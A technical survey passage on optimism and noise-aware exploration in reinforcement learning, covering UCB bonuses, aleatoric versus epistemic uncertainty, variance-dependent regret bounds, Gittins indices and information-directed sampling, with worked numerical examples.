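# Optimism under uncertainty and noise-aware exploration in reinforcement learning

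## Exploration and the two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. To explore, the agent must sometimes try an action of unknown value, at the risk of giving up a good reward for a poor one. Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a long-standing rule for exploration. An optimistic agent treats each action as if it were as good as the evidence plausibly allows, usually by ranking actions on the upper end of a confidence interval, so it favours actions it has little data on. Trying these actions normally reduces the uncertainty about their value. However, some actions have outcomes that stay unpredictable no matter how often the agent tries them, and an agent that cannot distinguish this noise from a lack of data may keep returning to those actions. Noise-aware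 exploration methods favour actions the agent has little data on, but give less weight to those with noisy observations.

### Bandits and decision processes

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. On every round, the agent picks one of several actions and receives a random reward from a fixed distribution that depends only on the action. These distributions are unknown to the agent. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over many rounds, so the only relevant property of an action a is its average reward, μ(a).

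Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two options without knowing their average payoffs. The quiet option pays 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The noisy option pays 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A single try of each is weak evidence of which is better. If the payoffs follow a normal distribution, the first payoff from the noisy option falls below 5 about 46 percent of the time. In most of those cases, an agent that tries each option once and then always picks the one with the higher average so far will settle on the quiet option and never learn that the noisy one pays more on average.

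Regret measures the damage. Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the regret of a single action as the expected reward of the best action minus the expected reward of the action taken. Summed over T rounds, with aₜ for the action in round t, this gives

Regret(T) = E[ Σₜ ( μ(best) − μ(aₜ) ) ].

The agent stuck on the quiet option loses 1 per round, or about 1,000 over 1,000 rounds. It cannot calculate this loss from its own experience, because the formula includes the average reward of the best action, which it does not know. Exploring adds some regret now but can prevent regret that would otherwise keep growing for ever. Sometimes only the final choice counts, as when a laboratory has a fixed budget of trials before it must commit. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the shortfall of that choice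 simple regret, and the problem of minimising it pure exploration. Unless otherwise stated, regret here means the running total.

In most problems an action also changes the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. The usual model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a) that may itself be random, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next, so that earlier history adds nothing. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less:

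Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 fifteen steps ahead counts for 0.86. Rewards and transitions can be random, so the return can be too, and its probability distribution is called the return distribution. The action value Q(s, a) is the mean return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. A bandit is a decision process with a single state, and if only the immediate reward counts, its action value is the mean reward μ(a).

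Regret carries over from bandits to decision processes with little change. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) defines the regret of an episode, one run of the task from start to finish, as the expected value under the best policy minus the expected value under the agent's own, and then sums the regret over episodes. Exploring is harder in a decision process, because the agent may have to pass through a string of unrewarding states to reach the one it is unsure about, whereas in a bandit it can try any option immediately.

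### Ignorance and noise

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data can remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, is randomness in the environment that remains however much data is collected. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts the toss of a coin with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who knows no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

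Both options involve both kinds of uncertainty. The agent is ignorant of each option's average payoff, and noise scatters single payoffs around that average. After n tries, the standard error of the observed average is the standard deviation divided by √n. Four tries are enough to estimate the quiet option's average to within about 0.5, but the noisy option needs 400 tries for the same precision. After 10,000 tries the agent knows the noisy option's average to within about 0.1, but its forecast of the next payoff is still off by about 10.

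Noise and ignorance are different kinds of uncertainty, but the noisier an option is, the more samples an agent needs to learn its average. Those samples may be worth taking. The averages here differ by only 1, so an agent can't reliably tell which is higher without many noisy samples, unless it has some other source of information about the noisy option. An agent may need to try an option four hundred times to find out, and another four hundred tries may then be wasted.

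### Where noise comes from

Noise is homoscedastic if its size is the same everywhere, and heteroscedastic if its size depends on the state or the action. The noise in the two options above is heteroscedastic, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. Much of bandit theory assumes homoscedastic noise. That assumption seldom holds in reinforcement learning, and Nikolov and colleagues trace the unequal noise to four sources.

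Rewards can vary more in some states, or after some actions, than in others. Random transitions have the same effect on returns, even if every reward is fixed. For example, an action that leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 20 has an average return of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. Hidden state can also make returns look random to an agent. If the agent sees only part of its surroundings, it may receive the same image of a door in several places where opening the door leads to different rewards.

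The remaining source is the learning process. Many agents improve their estimate of Q(s, a) by moving it towards a target, r + γQ(s′, a′), built from the reward just received and the agent's current estimate for the next state and action. Both that estimate and the choice of a′ depend on a policy that is still changing. For example, suppose a corridor always leads to a room with two doors, one worth 10 and the other nothing. While the agent opens doors at random, the value of walking down the corridor seems to jump between 10 and 0. Once the agent has learned which door to open, the jumping stops, even though the environment is the same. Nikolov and colleagues count randomness in both the policy and the environment as aleatoric. Policy noise fits the definition badly because it fades as learning proceeds, but at any given moment it disturbs the agent's estimates just as a random reward would.

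### Measuring the two kinds in bits

Standard deviations suffice for the bandit example. For comparing uncertainty about pictures, positions and payoffs on one scale, researchers turn to information theory. The entropy of a random outcome Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution p lies from another distribution q:

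D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ].

The divergence is 0 when p and q are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes the result. For a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, the divergence from a fair coin is 0.53 bits.

Now let θ stand for whatever the agent does not know about the world, such as the true chance that an option pays out. The mutual information I(θ; Y) is the average divergence between the forecast the agent would make if it knew θ and the forecast it makes without knowing it. It is symmetric. The amount that θ would tell the agent about Y equals the amount by which seeing Y would, on average, reduce its uncertainty about θ, and for this reason the same quantity also goes by the name of information gain. An identity then splits the total uncertainty in two:

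H(Y) = E[ H(Y | θ) ] + I(θ; Y).

The left side is the agent's total uncertainty about the next observation. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew θ, averaged over its beliefs about θ. The mutual information is the epistemic part. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still presents this as the standard decomposition and credits Depeweg and colleagues with formally stating it in 2018.

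Suppose each try of either option results in a win or a loss. The agent knows that the quiet option wins either every time or never and that the noisy option wins with probability 0.4 or 0.6, and it considers the two possibilities equally likely in each case. The agent therefore assigns a probability of one half to winning on the next try with either option, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit for both. For the quiet option, the whole bit is epistemic, and one try removes it. For the noisy option, 0.97 bits are aleatoric and 0.03 are epistemic. An agent that looked only at total uncertainty could not distinguish the two options.

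Averaging over every possible θ is infeasible for a neural network, so the common substitute is an ensemble, a handful of networks trained on similar data. The average entropy of the networks' predictions estimates the aleatoric term, and the spread among those predictions, called ensemble disagreement, estimates the epistemic term.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the identity but dispute calling its two terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. An agent that knows nothing about a win-or-lose option might treat every payout probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its aleatoric term is then 0.72 bits and its epistemic term 0.28, even if the option always pays and so has no noise. They argue that complete ignorance should give the highest possible epistemic score, yet an agent that knows the option pays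 either always or never, and thinks both equally likely, scores higher, at 1 bit.

The objection is sound if the aim is to measure how ignorant the agent is, but it has less force if the aim is to decide what to try next, because the agent learns more from one observation in the always-or-never case. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) provides some evidence for this reading, using models simple enough for exact calculation. In these models, the mutual information was a fairly coarse estimate of how far a model's predictive uncertainty would fall in the long run, and a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters. Both estimates became more accurate with more data. The paper does not claim that the result holds in general, but it gives a reason to treat both terms as the agent's own estimates, which can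 be far off when it has seen little data.

### Noise relative to a model

The split between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the model class, the set of descriptions of the world the agent chooses among. Suppose a lamp beside the noisy option is lit on half of the rounds at random, and the option gives a reward of 16 when the lamp is lit and −4 when it is dark. The average is still 6 and the standard deviation still 10. All of this variation is noise to an agent whose model leaves out the lamp. An agent that records the lamp faces no noise, but it has to learn two rewards instead of one average. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the general point that adding features to the description of a case tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, since the richer model needs more data. An agent that sees the lamp before choosing can take the 16 when it is lit and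 the quiet option's 5 when it is dark, for an average of 10.5 a round, compared with 5 for an agent that rejected the noisy option because of its noise.

"More data can remove" needs a similar qualification, because it matters which data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two places to take a sample. In the first, the observations are fair coin flips, and in the second, every observation equals a hidden bit. A learner who wants to predict the second place but samples only from the first will always have 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, though a single sample from the second would remove it. Young's argument is aimed at the usual practice in supervised learning, where the data come from a fixed source, whereas an exploring agent chooses its source. In the bandit, for example, trying the quiet option never reveals the noisy option's average.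 For an exploring agent, epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty it could remove by collecting the right observations.

Young also analyzes the case where observations in the second place are noisy, each differing from the hidden bit with probability ε. After k samples, the remaining epistemic uncertainty is at most (2√(ε(1−ε)))ᵏ, in natural-logarithm units. With ε = 0.1, this bound drops by 40 percent with every sample. With ε = 0.4, as in the earlier noisy win-or-lose option, it drops by only 2 percent per sample, so learning is still possible but slow.

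Exploration can fail when an agent doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent rewarded for failed predictions may stay indefinitely in states it already understands if their outcomes remain random. The standard illustration is the noisy TV, a screen in the agent's world that shows an endless stream of unpredictable images from which the agent learns nothing useful. An agent that seeks out whatever it cannot predict will stay in front of the screen.

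## How optimism chooses, and what noise costs it

To judge how good an option might plausibly be, an optimistic agent needs a limit on how far an observed average can stray from the true one. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Bandit Algorithms*, derive such a limit. Suppose an option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let m be the average of n payoffs. The probability that m falls short of μ by ε or more is at most exp(−nε²/2σ²). Setting this expression equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the upper confidence bound, or UCB:

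UCB = m + σ √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n ).

The true mean exceeds this bound with probability at most δ. On each round, the agent computes the bound for every option and picks the one with the highest. The formula also holds for other kinds of noise if their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. In practice, δ has to be somewhat smaller than the derivation suggests, because n itself depends on the payoffs the agent has already seen.

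The second term is the exploration bonus, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a high-probability upper bound on the error of the estimated mean. Noise therefore affects the bonus only by slowing the estimation of the mean. With δ = 0.01, the bonus after four tries is 1.5 for the quiet option (standard deviation 1) and 15 for the noisy option (standard deviation 10).

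### Why an optimistic choice pays off or corrects itself

Suppose the confidence bounds hold for every option, in both directions, and the agent picks option i, whose bonus is b. The agent picked it because its upper bound was the highest, so that bound is at least as high as the best option's upper bound, which is at least the best option's true mean. The observed average of option i is also at most b above its own true mean. Together these facts give

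μ(best) ≤ mᵢ + b ≤ μᵢ + 2b.

The expected loss from the choice is therefore at most twice the bonus, or 2b. When the bonus is large, the loss may be large too, but observing the payoff shrinks the bonus and makes the same mistake less likely. The agent can choose an option whose mean is Δ below the best only while 2b is at least Δ, so it picks that option at most about 8σ² ln(1/δ)/Δ² times.

If the upper bound of the best option drops below its true mean, the agent may abandon that option and lose a fixed amount on every later round. A very small δ makes this unlikely, but the agent then keeps trying inferior options for longer. Lattimore and Szepesvári first set δ = 1/T² for a run of T rounds, which gives about 16σ² ln T/Δ² tries of an inferior option. They then reduce the leading term to 2σ² ln T/Δ² by using a slightly smaller bonus and a more careful proof.

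The agent does not need to know the gap Δ for any of this. A simpler strategy is to try every option a fixed number of times and then commit to the one with the higher average, but the right number of tries depends on the gap. Lattimore and Szepesvári compared this strategy with UCB in simulations with two options, 1,000 rounds and normal noise of standard deviation 1. The simpler strategy did slightly better than UCB when they tuned the number of tries to the true gap, but no single number worked well for all gaps.

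### Bonuses in decision processes

In a decision process, the agent can count how often it has taken action a in state s and add a bonus that shrinks with this count, n(s, a). A simple version computes

Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + c / √n(s, a),

where r̂ and P̂ are the average reward and the transition frequencies observed so far, c is a constant, and V(s′) is the highest action value in the next state. Since V(s′) already contains the bonuses of later states, a rarely visited state raises the value of every action on the way to it. The agent will therefore cross a string of unrewarding states to reach it.

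A constant c treats all state-action pairs as equally noisy. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, analyze an algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation, that estimates the noise of each pair separately. After every episode of H steps it works backwards from the last step, adding to each action value the bonus

c₁ √( Var[V(s′)] L / n ) + c₂ √( Var[r] L / n ) + c₃ H L / n,

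where L is a logarithmic factor and both variances are estimates from the agent's own data. The first term covers random transitions, which matter only to the extent that the possible next states differ in value. An action that leads at random to a state worth 0 or a state worth 20 has a large first term, but if both states are worth 10, the term is zero. The last term covers the error in the variance estimates themselves, and it shrinks faster than the other two.

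### How much sampling noise makes unavoidable

UCB tries an inferior option more often if that option is noisier. Some of this extra sampling might be a defect of the rule, and some might be necessary for any agent that wants to find the best option. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 how much is necessary. Their lower bound applies to every consistent algorithm, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem of the kind considered. This condition excludes an agent that always picks the same option, which has no regret if that option happens to be the best. For normal payoffs of known variance, a consistent algorithm must try an option with gap Δ at least about

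2σ² ln T / Δ²

times in the long run.

The bound holds because the agent has to rule out a second problem, identical except that the inferior option's mean is slightly above that of the current best. If the options are unrelated, only payoffs from the inferior option can distinguish the two problems. Each such payoff provides on average Δ²/2σ² units of evidence, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two normal distributions in natural-logarithm units. An agent that neglected this option in the second problem would lose reward on almost every round, so it must keep the chance of doing so by mistake to about 1/T. That level of certainty takes ln T units of evidence, and dividing by the evidence per payoff gives the bound.

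For a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives 0.7, or about one try, when σ = 0.1. It gives 74 tries when σ = 1 and 295 when σ = 2, which loses about 147 in total reward. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of tries. Refined UCB matches the lower bound, so no consistent algorithm can do substantially better in the long run without additional information.

The σ in the formula is the noise level of the inferior option. Trying the best option causes no regret, so its noise doesn't appear in the long-run regret. In the earlier example, where the noisy option has an average reward of 6 and the quiet one 5, the agent has to rule out the quiet option, which takes about 18 tries in 10,000 rounds. If the noisy option's average were 4 instead, the agent would need about 1,840 tries to rule it out.

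We can now define wasted exploration as sampling an inferior option more often than a consistent algorithm with the same knowledge would need to rule it out. By this standard, 295 tries of an option with σ = 2 and a gap of 0.5 are necessary, while most of 3,000 tries would be wasted. The phrase "with the same knowledge" matters because the bound assumes that the agent can learn about an option only by trying it. If a quieter duplicate of the option were available, for example, many of those 295 tries would be unnecessary. The bound also applies to the long run, so it can't be used to label any single try as wasted, and in a short run the formula can give more tries than there are rounds.

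### One noise level for all options

An optimistic agent wastes samples if it assumes the same noise everywhere. If it does not know each option's noise, it could protect itself by using the largest plausible σ for all of them. With σ = 10 for both options in the example, the quiet option's bonus is ten times as wide as it should be, and in the long run the agent tries that option about 200 ln T times when 2 ln T would be enough. Assuming σ = 1 for both options would be worse, because the noisy option's bonus would be far too narrow and a few unlucky payoffs could make the agent abandon the better option for good.

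UCB1, a widely used version for payoffs in a known range, has this fault, because its bonus depends on the range and the number of tries but not on the observed variance. Its inventors noticed that a variant using estimated variances, UCB1-Tuned, performed much better in experiments. They did not prove a regret bound for it, and *UCB-min* (2026) still lists it as lacking one. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2009), in *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits*, supplied the theory for a related rule, UCB-V. *A Framework for Fair Evaluation of Variance-Aware Bandit Algorithms* (2025) gives its index, which in the notation used here, and with the tuning constants left out, is

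m + √( 2 v ln t / n ) + 3 b ln t / n,

where v is the observed variance of the option's payoffs, b is the width of their range and t is the current round. The last term is needed because the observed variance may itself be wrong. An option that usually pays nothing and occasionally pays a lot will often show a variance of zero after a few tries, and without the last term the agent could dismiss it too early.

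With this kind of bonus, the number of tries of an inferior option grows in proportion to (σ²/Δ² + b/Δ) ln T. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 (so b = 1), the gap Δ is 0.01 and the standard deviation σ is 0.05, the expression in brackets is 125. For a rule that assumes the largest variance possible in this range, 0.25, the corresponding figure is 2,500. The constants in front differ, but the reduction in tries is clearly large. The b/Δ term remains even if the option has no noise, because its variance isn't known in advance.

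Variance estimates lower average regret but do not eliminate very bad runs. According to *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010), the tail of the regret distribution has the same form for UCB1 and UCB-V. UCB-V also requires the range of the payoffs to be known. For heavy-tailed payoffs, Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a method that splits the payoffs into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of these averages. If an upper bound on the variance is known, the regret is of the same order as for normally distributed noise, although with larger constants.

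### Variance-dependent guarantees for decision processes

Similar results for decision processes now show that an agent can benefit from a low-noise environment without knowing beforehand that the noise is low. Suppose the agent plays K episodes in an environment with S states and A actions, and the total reward of an episode never exceeds 1. The smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee in the worst case grows as √(SAK). If rewards and transitions are deterministic, an algorithm can achieve regret of order SA, which does not grow with K apart from logarithmic factors. For a long time, no single algorithm achieved both bounds.

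An algorithm from 2019, Euler, had a bound that depended on the largest variance of any single step, multiplied by the number of steps in an episode. This can greatly overstate the noise, because an episode with limited total reward cannot be very noisy at every step. Zhou, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Sharp Variance-Dependent Bounds in Reinforcement Learning*, instead add up the variance along the path the agent actually takes. At each step they count the variance of the reward and the variance of the next state's best achievable value. Their version of Monotonic Value Propagation has regret of order

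√( SA · Var ) + Γ SA,

up to logarithmic factors, where Var is the total over all episodes and Γ is the largest number of states to which a single action can lead. This bound is optimal for both stochastic and deterministic environments.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the worst-case bound for 100 states, 4 actions and 10 million episodes is about 63,000. If the variance totals only 0.01 per episode and each action can lead to two states, the new bound is about 7,100, and it falls to 400 in a deterministic environment.

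Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, proved the first optimal bounds of this kind for tasks that never reset, again with nearly constant regret if the environment is deterministic. Rewards in their model are a fixed function of state and action, so the only randomness comes from transitions. The remaining terms of the bound depend on how much the starting state can affect total future reward. An agent that knows this quantity in advance can achieve terms proportional to it, but they prove that an agent without this knowledge cannot avoid terms that grow with its square. As with the range term in UCB-V, not knowing the scale of the problem adds to the regret bound even when there is no noise.

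Chen and colleagues studied how variance and gaps combine, which gives a closer counterpart to the Lai-Robbins bound. They prove that regret must grow at least in proportion to

Σ min(H², Var) / Δ · ln K,

where the sum runs over the inferior actions at each state and step. Var here is the largest total variance of an episode given that the agent reaches some particular state, however rarely it does so. The average noise of an episode can be close to zero and the bound still large, if a seldom-visited part of the environment is noisy. Over enough episodes the agent has to find the best action there too.

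The same pattern appears when the agent describes states by features instead of listing them in a table. In *Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an algorithm for a linear model with d features has regret of order d√Var + d², so the main term again vanishes in a deterministic environment. Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs*, proved matching upper and lower bounds for a model in which transition probabilities follow a logistic formula. All of these guarantees depend on a table or a fixed set of features, so they do not cover agents that learn their own description of the world with a neural network.

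The noisy TV illustrates the limits of the tabular results. If all its images lead to equally valuable situations, the variance of the next state's value is zero, and the screen adds nothing to the main term of the bound. But S counts every distinct image as a state. An agent that treats each new image as a new state will always have some unvisited states, and their bonuses will stay high. The guarantee still holds, but S is so large that the bound is too loose to be useful.

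### Optimism about returns

A different fault arises if the agent bases its bonus on the spread of the returns. Agents that estimate each action's return distribution can favour actions with high upper tails, either by adding a multiple of the standard deviation σ to the mean or by ranking actions on an upper quantile. When the agent has rarely tried a noisy action, both σ and σ/√n, the standard error of the mean after n trials, are large, so the two kinds of bonus behave alike at first. As data accumulate, σ/√n goes to zero but σ stays the same, so the noisy action keeps a bonus based on σ however often the agent tries it.

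Suppose the noisy option's reward averages 4 with a standard deviation of 10, and the quiet option's reward still averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that adds 0.2 standard deviations to each mean scores the noisy option at 6 and the quiet one at 5.2. It picks the noisy option and earns 1 less per round on average, even after a million tries, when its estimates of both means are almost exact. The UCB rule with δ = 1/10,000 would also favour the noisy option at first. After about 1,840 tries of that option, its bonus would drop to 1 and its upper bound to about 5, and the agent would switch to the quiet option.

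UCB is optimistic about the mean, whereas a bonus for the spread of returns is optimistic about the next outcome, which in effect makes the agent risk-seeking. Every try this bonus causes after the agent has identified the better option is wasted exploration. The fault is easy to miss in tests because, if the noisy option happens to return 6 on average, the agent in the example picks the right option and has very low regret.

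The variance-aware bonuses for decision processes also contain a standard deviation, but they divide it by the square root of the visit count. In large problems an agent rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so it has no useful count to divide by. Optimistic actor-critic methods, for instance, replace the count with the disagreement between several estimates of the mean return.

### Actions that are worth taking only for information

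An optimistic agent with perfectly calibrated bonuses can still explore badly, because it never takes an action it believes to be inferior, even if it would learn a lot about other actions from the result. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, show this in a linear bandit, where each action's average payoff is a known combination of a few unknown numbers. In their example, the noise is the same for all actions.

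One version of the problem has two unknown numbers, x and y, and three options. Option A gives an average reward of x, option B gives y, and option C gives 0.99x + 0.02y. The true values are x = 1 and y = 0, so the average rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.99 for C. Each option's reward has a standard deviation of 1. The agent soon learns x by trying A, but it still has to decide between A and C, and C is better only if y is greater than 0.5.

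It can settle this in two ways. The first is to compare A and C. Detecting their difference of 0.01 takes about 20,000 ln T tries of C, and each try loses only 0.01 in expected reward, for a total loss of 200 ln T. The second is to try B, which measures y directly. Each try of B loses 1, but about 8 ln T tries are enough to rule out a y above 0.5, so the total loss is 8 ln T. Over a million rounds, the loss is about 2,760 from comparing A and C and 110 from trying B.

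An optimistic agent takes the route with more regret. It tries B only while B might be the best option, and stops once the upper bound on y falls below 1. At that point y could still be as high as 0.5, so the agent has to keep trying C. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that the ratio between an optimistic agent's regret and the lowest achievable regret can be made arbitrarily large by making C similar enough to A. They show that Thompson sampling has the same problem. In this rival method, the agent draws a random guess at the unknown numbers from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if the guess were right. Once it is fairly sure that B is worse than A, it almost never draws a guess that would make it try B.

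Lattimore and Szepesvári also construct an algorithm that does achieve the lowest possible regret in the long run. It first tries a basic set of options a few times, uses the results to calculate how often to try each option, and then follows that plan. If later data contradict the first estimates, it discards everything and switches to UCB. They call the strategy naive, and their proof covers only the limit of very long runs. Optimism and Thompson sampling are both close to optimal in worst-case regret, which is why the problem had gone unnoticed in linear bandits.

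The fault still appears in finite runs. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) reports simulations with the same three kinds of option, in which the standard optimistic algorithm and Thompson sampling had much higher regret than the paper's new algorithms. The best of these performed about as well as information-directed sampling, which weighs an action's expected regret against the information it provides. The new algorithms divide the square of an option's estimated gap by a measure of how uncertain its value is, so they can still choose an option that looks poor if the agent has enough to learn from it.

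In their textbook, Lattimore and Szepesvári say optimism works well when each action provides information about its own value and none about the value of any other action. A bandit with unrelated actions meets both conditions, so the extra tries a noisy action needs are mostly unavoidable there. If the actions are related, the agent may get the same information from another action while giving up less reward.

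## What a noisy sample is worth, and information-directed sampling

When an optimistic agent has tried two options equally often, it gives the noisier one a larger bonus because its estimate of that option's average payoff is less precise. But each payoff from the noisier option is also weaker evidence about that average, so noise seems to make an option both more and less worth sampling.

Suppose the agent's initial belief about each of two options is a normal distribution with variance 1. The noise variance is 0.25 for the quiet option and 4 for the noisy one. Let ρ be the standard deviation of an option's noise, and let σ now stand for the standard deviation of the agent's current belief about the option's mean. After n tries, the variance of that belief, called the posterior variance, is

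σ² = 1 / (1 + n/ρ²).

With ten tries of each, σ is 0.16 for the quiet option and 0.53 for the noisy one. If the bonus is a fixed multiple of σ, the noisy option's bonus is 3.4 times as wide. The information gain of the next payoff, measured in natural-logarithm units or nats, is

½ ln(1 + σ²/ρ²),

which comes to 0.047 nats for the quiet option and 0.034 for the noisy one. An optimistic agent would sample the noisy option next, while an agent that maximised information gain would sample the quiet one.

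The bonus depends on how much the agent still has to learn about the mean. Information gain depends on the proportion of this uncertainty that the next payoff will remove, so halving a small uncertainty counts for as much as halving a large one. In absolute terms the order is reversed, because the next payoff reduces the posterior variance by 0.019 for the noisy option and only 0.002 for the quiet one. The reduction equals

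σ⁴ / (σ² + ρ²),

which is also the variance of the shift that the next payoff will cause in the agent's estimate. The typical shift is 0.14 for the noisy option and 0.05 for the quiet one. These shifts matter because a payoff can change the agent's choice only by moving an estimate.

The formula also shows how the contradiction arises. Greater uncertainty about the mean makes the next sample more useful, and greater noise makes it less useful. After equal numbers of tries, the noisy option has both a more uncertain mean and noisier samples.

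### The optimal bonus

The optimal exploration bonus is known exactly for one kind of problem, in which the options are unrelated, their true means stay constant, and the agent maximises total reward discounted by a factor γ per round. John Gittins showed that the best strategy is to compute an index for each option separately and pick the option with the highest index. The index is defined by an imaginary choice in which, on every round, the agent can either try the option or retire for good on a fixed salary. It is the salary at which retiring at once and trying the option are equally attractive. The index is higher than the option's estimated mean because the agent can try the option for a while, stay if the payoffs are good and retire if they are not. The optimal exploration bonus is the index minus the estimated mean.

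*Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* (Yao, 2006) proved that this bonus never rises with observation noise if the true means are constant and everything else stays the same. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) extended the result to means that drift.

The proof works by simulation. Suppose two agents each have an option with the same true mean, but the noise in the first agent's payoffs has variance 1 and the noise in the second's has variance 4. The first agent can add random numbers of variance 3 to its payoffs, which makes them statistically identical to the second agent's. It can then copy any rule the second agent uses to decide when to retire, and it earns the same on average because the added numbers average zero. The first agent can therefore do at least as well as the second, and may do better by using its less noisy payoffs directly. So the less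 noisy option's index, and therefore its bonus, must be at least as high.

The theorem holds the posterior variance, the drift and the discount factor fixed. Yao tabulates exact indices, from which we can calculate the size of the effect. For an option with a posterior variance of 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the optimal bonus is 0.19 if the noise variance is 1, about 0.08 if it is 10, and about 0.03 if it is 100. A bonus of two posterior standard deviations would be 0.63 in all three cases. Halving the posterior variance would take ten more tries at a noise variance of 1 and a thousand at 100, but with this discount factor, rewards more than a few dozen rounds away count for little.

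The comparison changes if the options have had equal numbers of tries. Smith and Villar (2017), in *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, used the index to assign patients to treatments in simulated clinical trials. They use a flat prior on the means, so the posterior variance after n tries is ρ²/n. The optimal bonus is then ρ times a number that depends only on n and γ. For ten tries and γ = 0.95 this number is 0.19, which gives a bonus of 0.095 for the quiet option in the example (ρ = 0.5) and 0.38 for the noisy one (ρ = 2). A prior variance of 1 lowers the noisy option's bonus to about 0.3, still roughly three times the quiet option's. An optimistic agent is therefore right to favour the noisy option here. This is consistent with the theorem because the two options have different posterior variances.

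Optimism sets the wrong bonus size, and the error depends on the agent's patience. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proved that as the discount factor γ approaches 1, the optimal index approaches the γ-quantile of the agent's belief about the mean. That quantile is an upper confidence bound that depends on the noise only through the posterior variance, since a sufficiently patient agent has time to average out any amount of noise.

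Convergence to this limit is slow. At γ = 0.995 and a posterior variance of 0.1, the quantile lies 0.81 above the mean, while the exact bonuses from Yao's table are 0.43, 0.23 and 0.09 for noise variances of 1, 10 and 100. Russo therefore warns that UCB can explore wastefully if the noise is large relative to the time horizon.

### Noise and drift

An option's payoff can also be hard to predict because its true mean changes. In Piray's model, the mean moves each round by a random amount with variance v, called the volatility. Both noise and volatility make the next payoff less predictable, but they have opposite effects on the optimal bonus. If the posterior variance, noise and discount factor are fixed, the bonus never falls as volatility rises.

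If an option's mean reward drifts a little each round and its rewards have no noise, one try reveals the current mean exactly, and after a few rounds without a try there is something new to learn. If the mean is constant and the rewards are noisy, each new reward adds less information than the last, and even a long wait between tries creates nothing new to learn.

The proof relies on the agent's freedom to retire. If its estimate rises, it keeps the option and collects the gain, and if the estimate falls far enough, it retires. Retiring limits its losses without limiting its gains, so it benefits from anything that makes its estimate likely to move further. Volatility does this by adding uncertainty for the next payoff to resolve. Noise has the opposite effect because the agent gives less weight to each payoff, so its estimate moves less.

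In practice the posterior variance does not stay fixed when the noise rises. If the agent tries a drifting option on every round, its posterior variance settles at

( √(v² + 4vρ²) − v ) / 2.

With a volatility of 4, the posterior variance is 4.3 for a noise variance of 9 and 58 for a noise variance of 900. Piray found that in agents making their own choices, this growth outweighed the direct effect of noise on the bonus. The claim that noise lowers the bonus therefore applies to two options the agent knows equally well, and it does not imply that a good agent will try noisy options less often. If options drift even when the agent leaves them alone, the Gittins index still measures the value of one option by itself, but picking the option with the highest index is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

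### Every action in a quiet and a noisy version

When options are unrelated, an agent can learn about a noisy one only by sampling it. Kirschner and Krause (2018), in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*, construct a problem in which the agent can learn about a noisy action without sampling it. They take any bandit problem, duplicate every action and increase the noise on the copies. The agent knows that an action and its copy have the same mean reward, so it can learn about both by sampling either. It should always choose the original, because a less noisy sample gives it more information about that mean.

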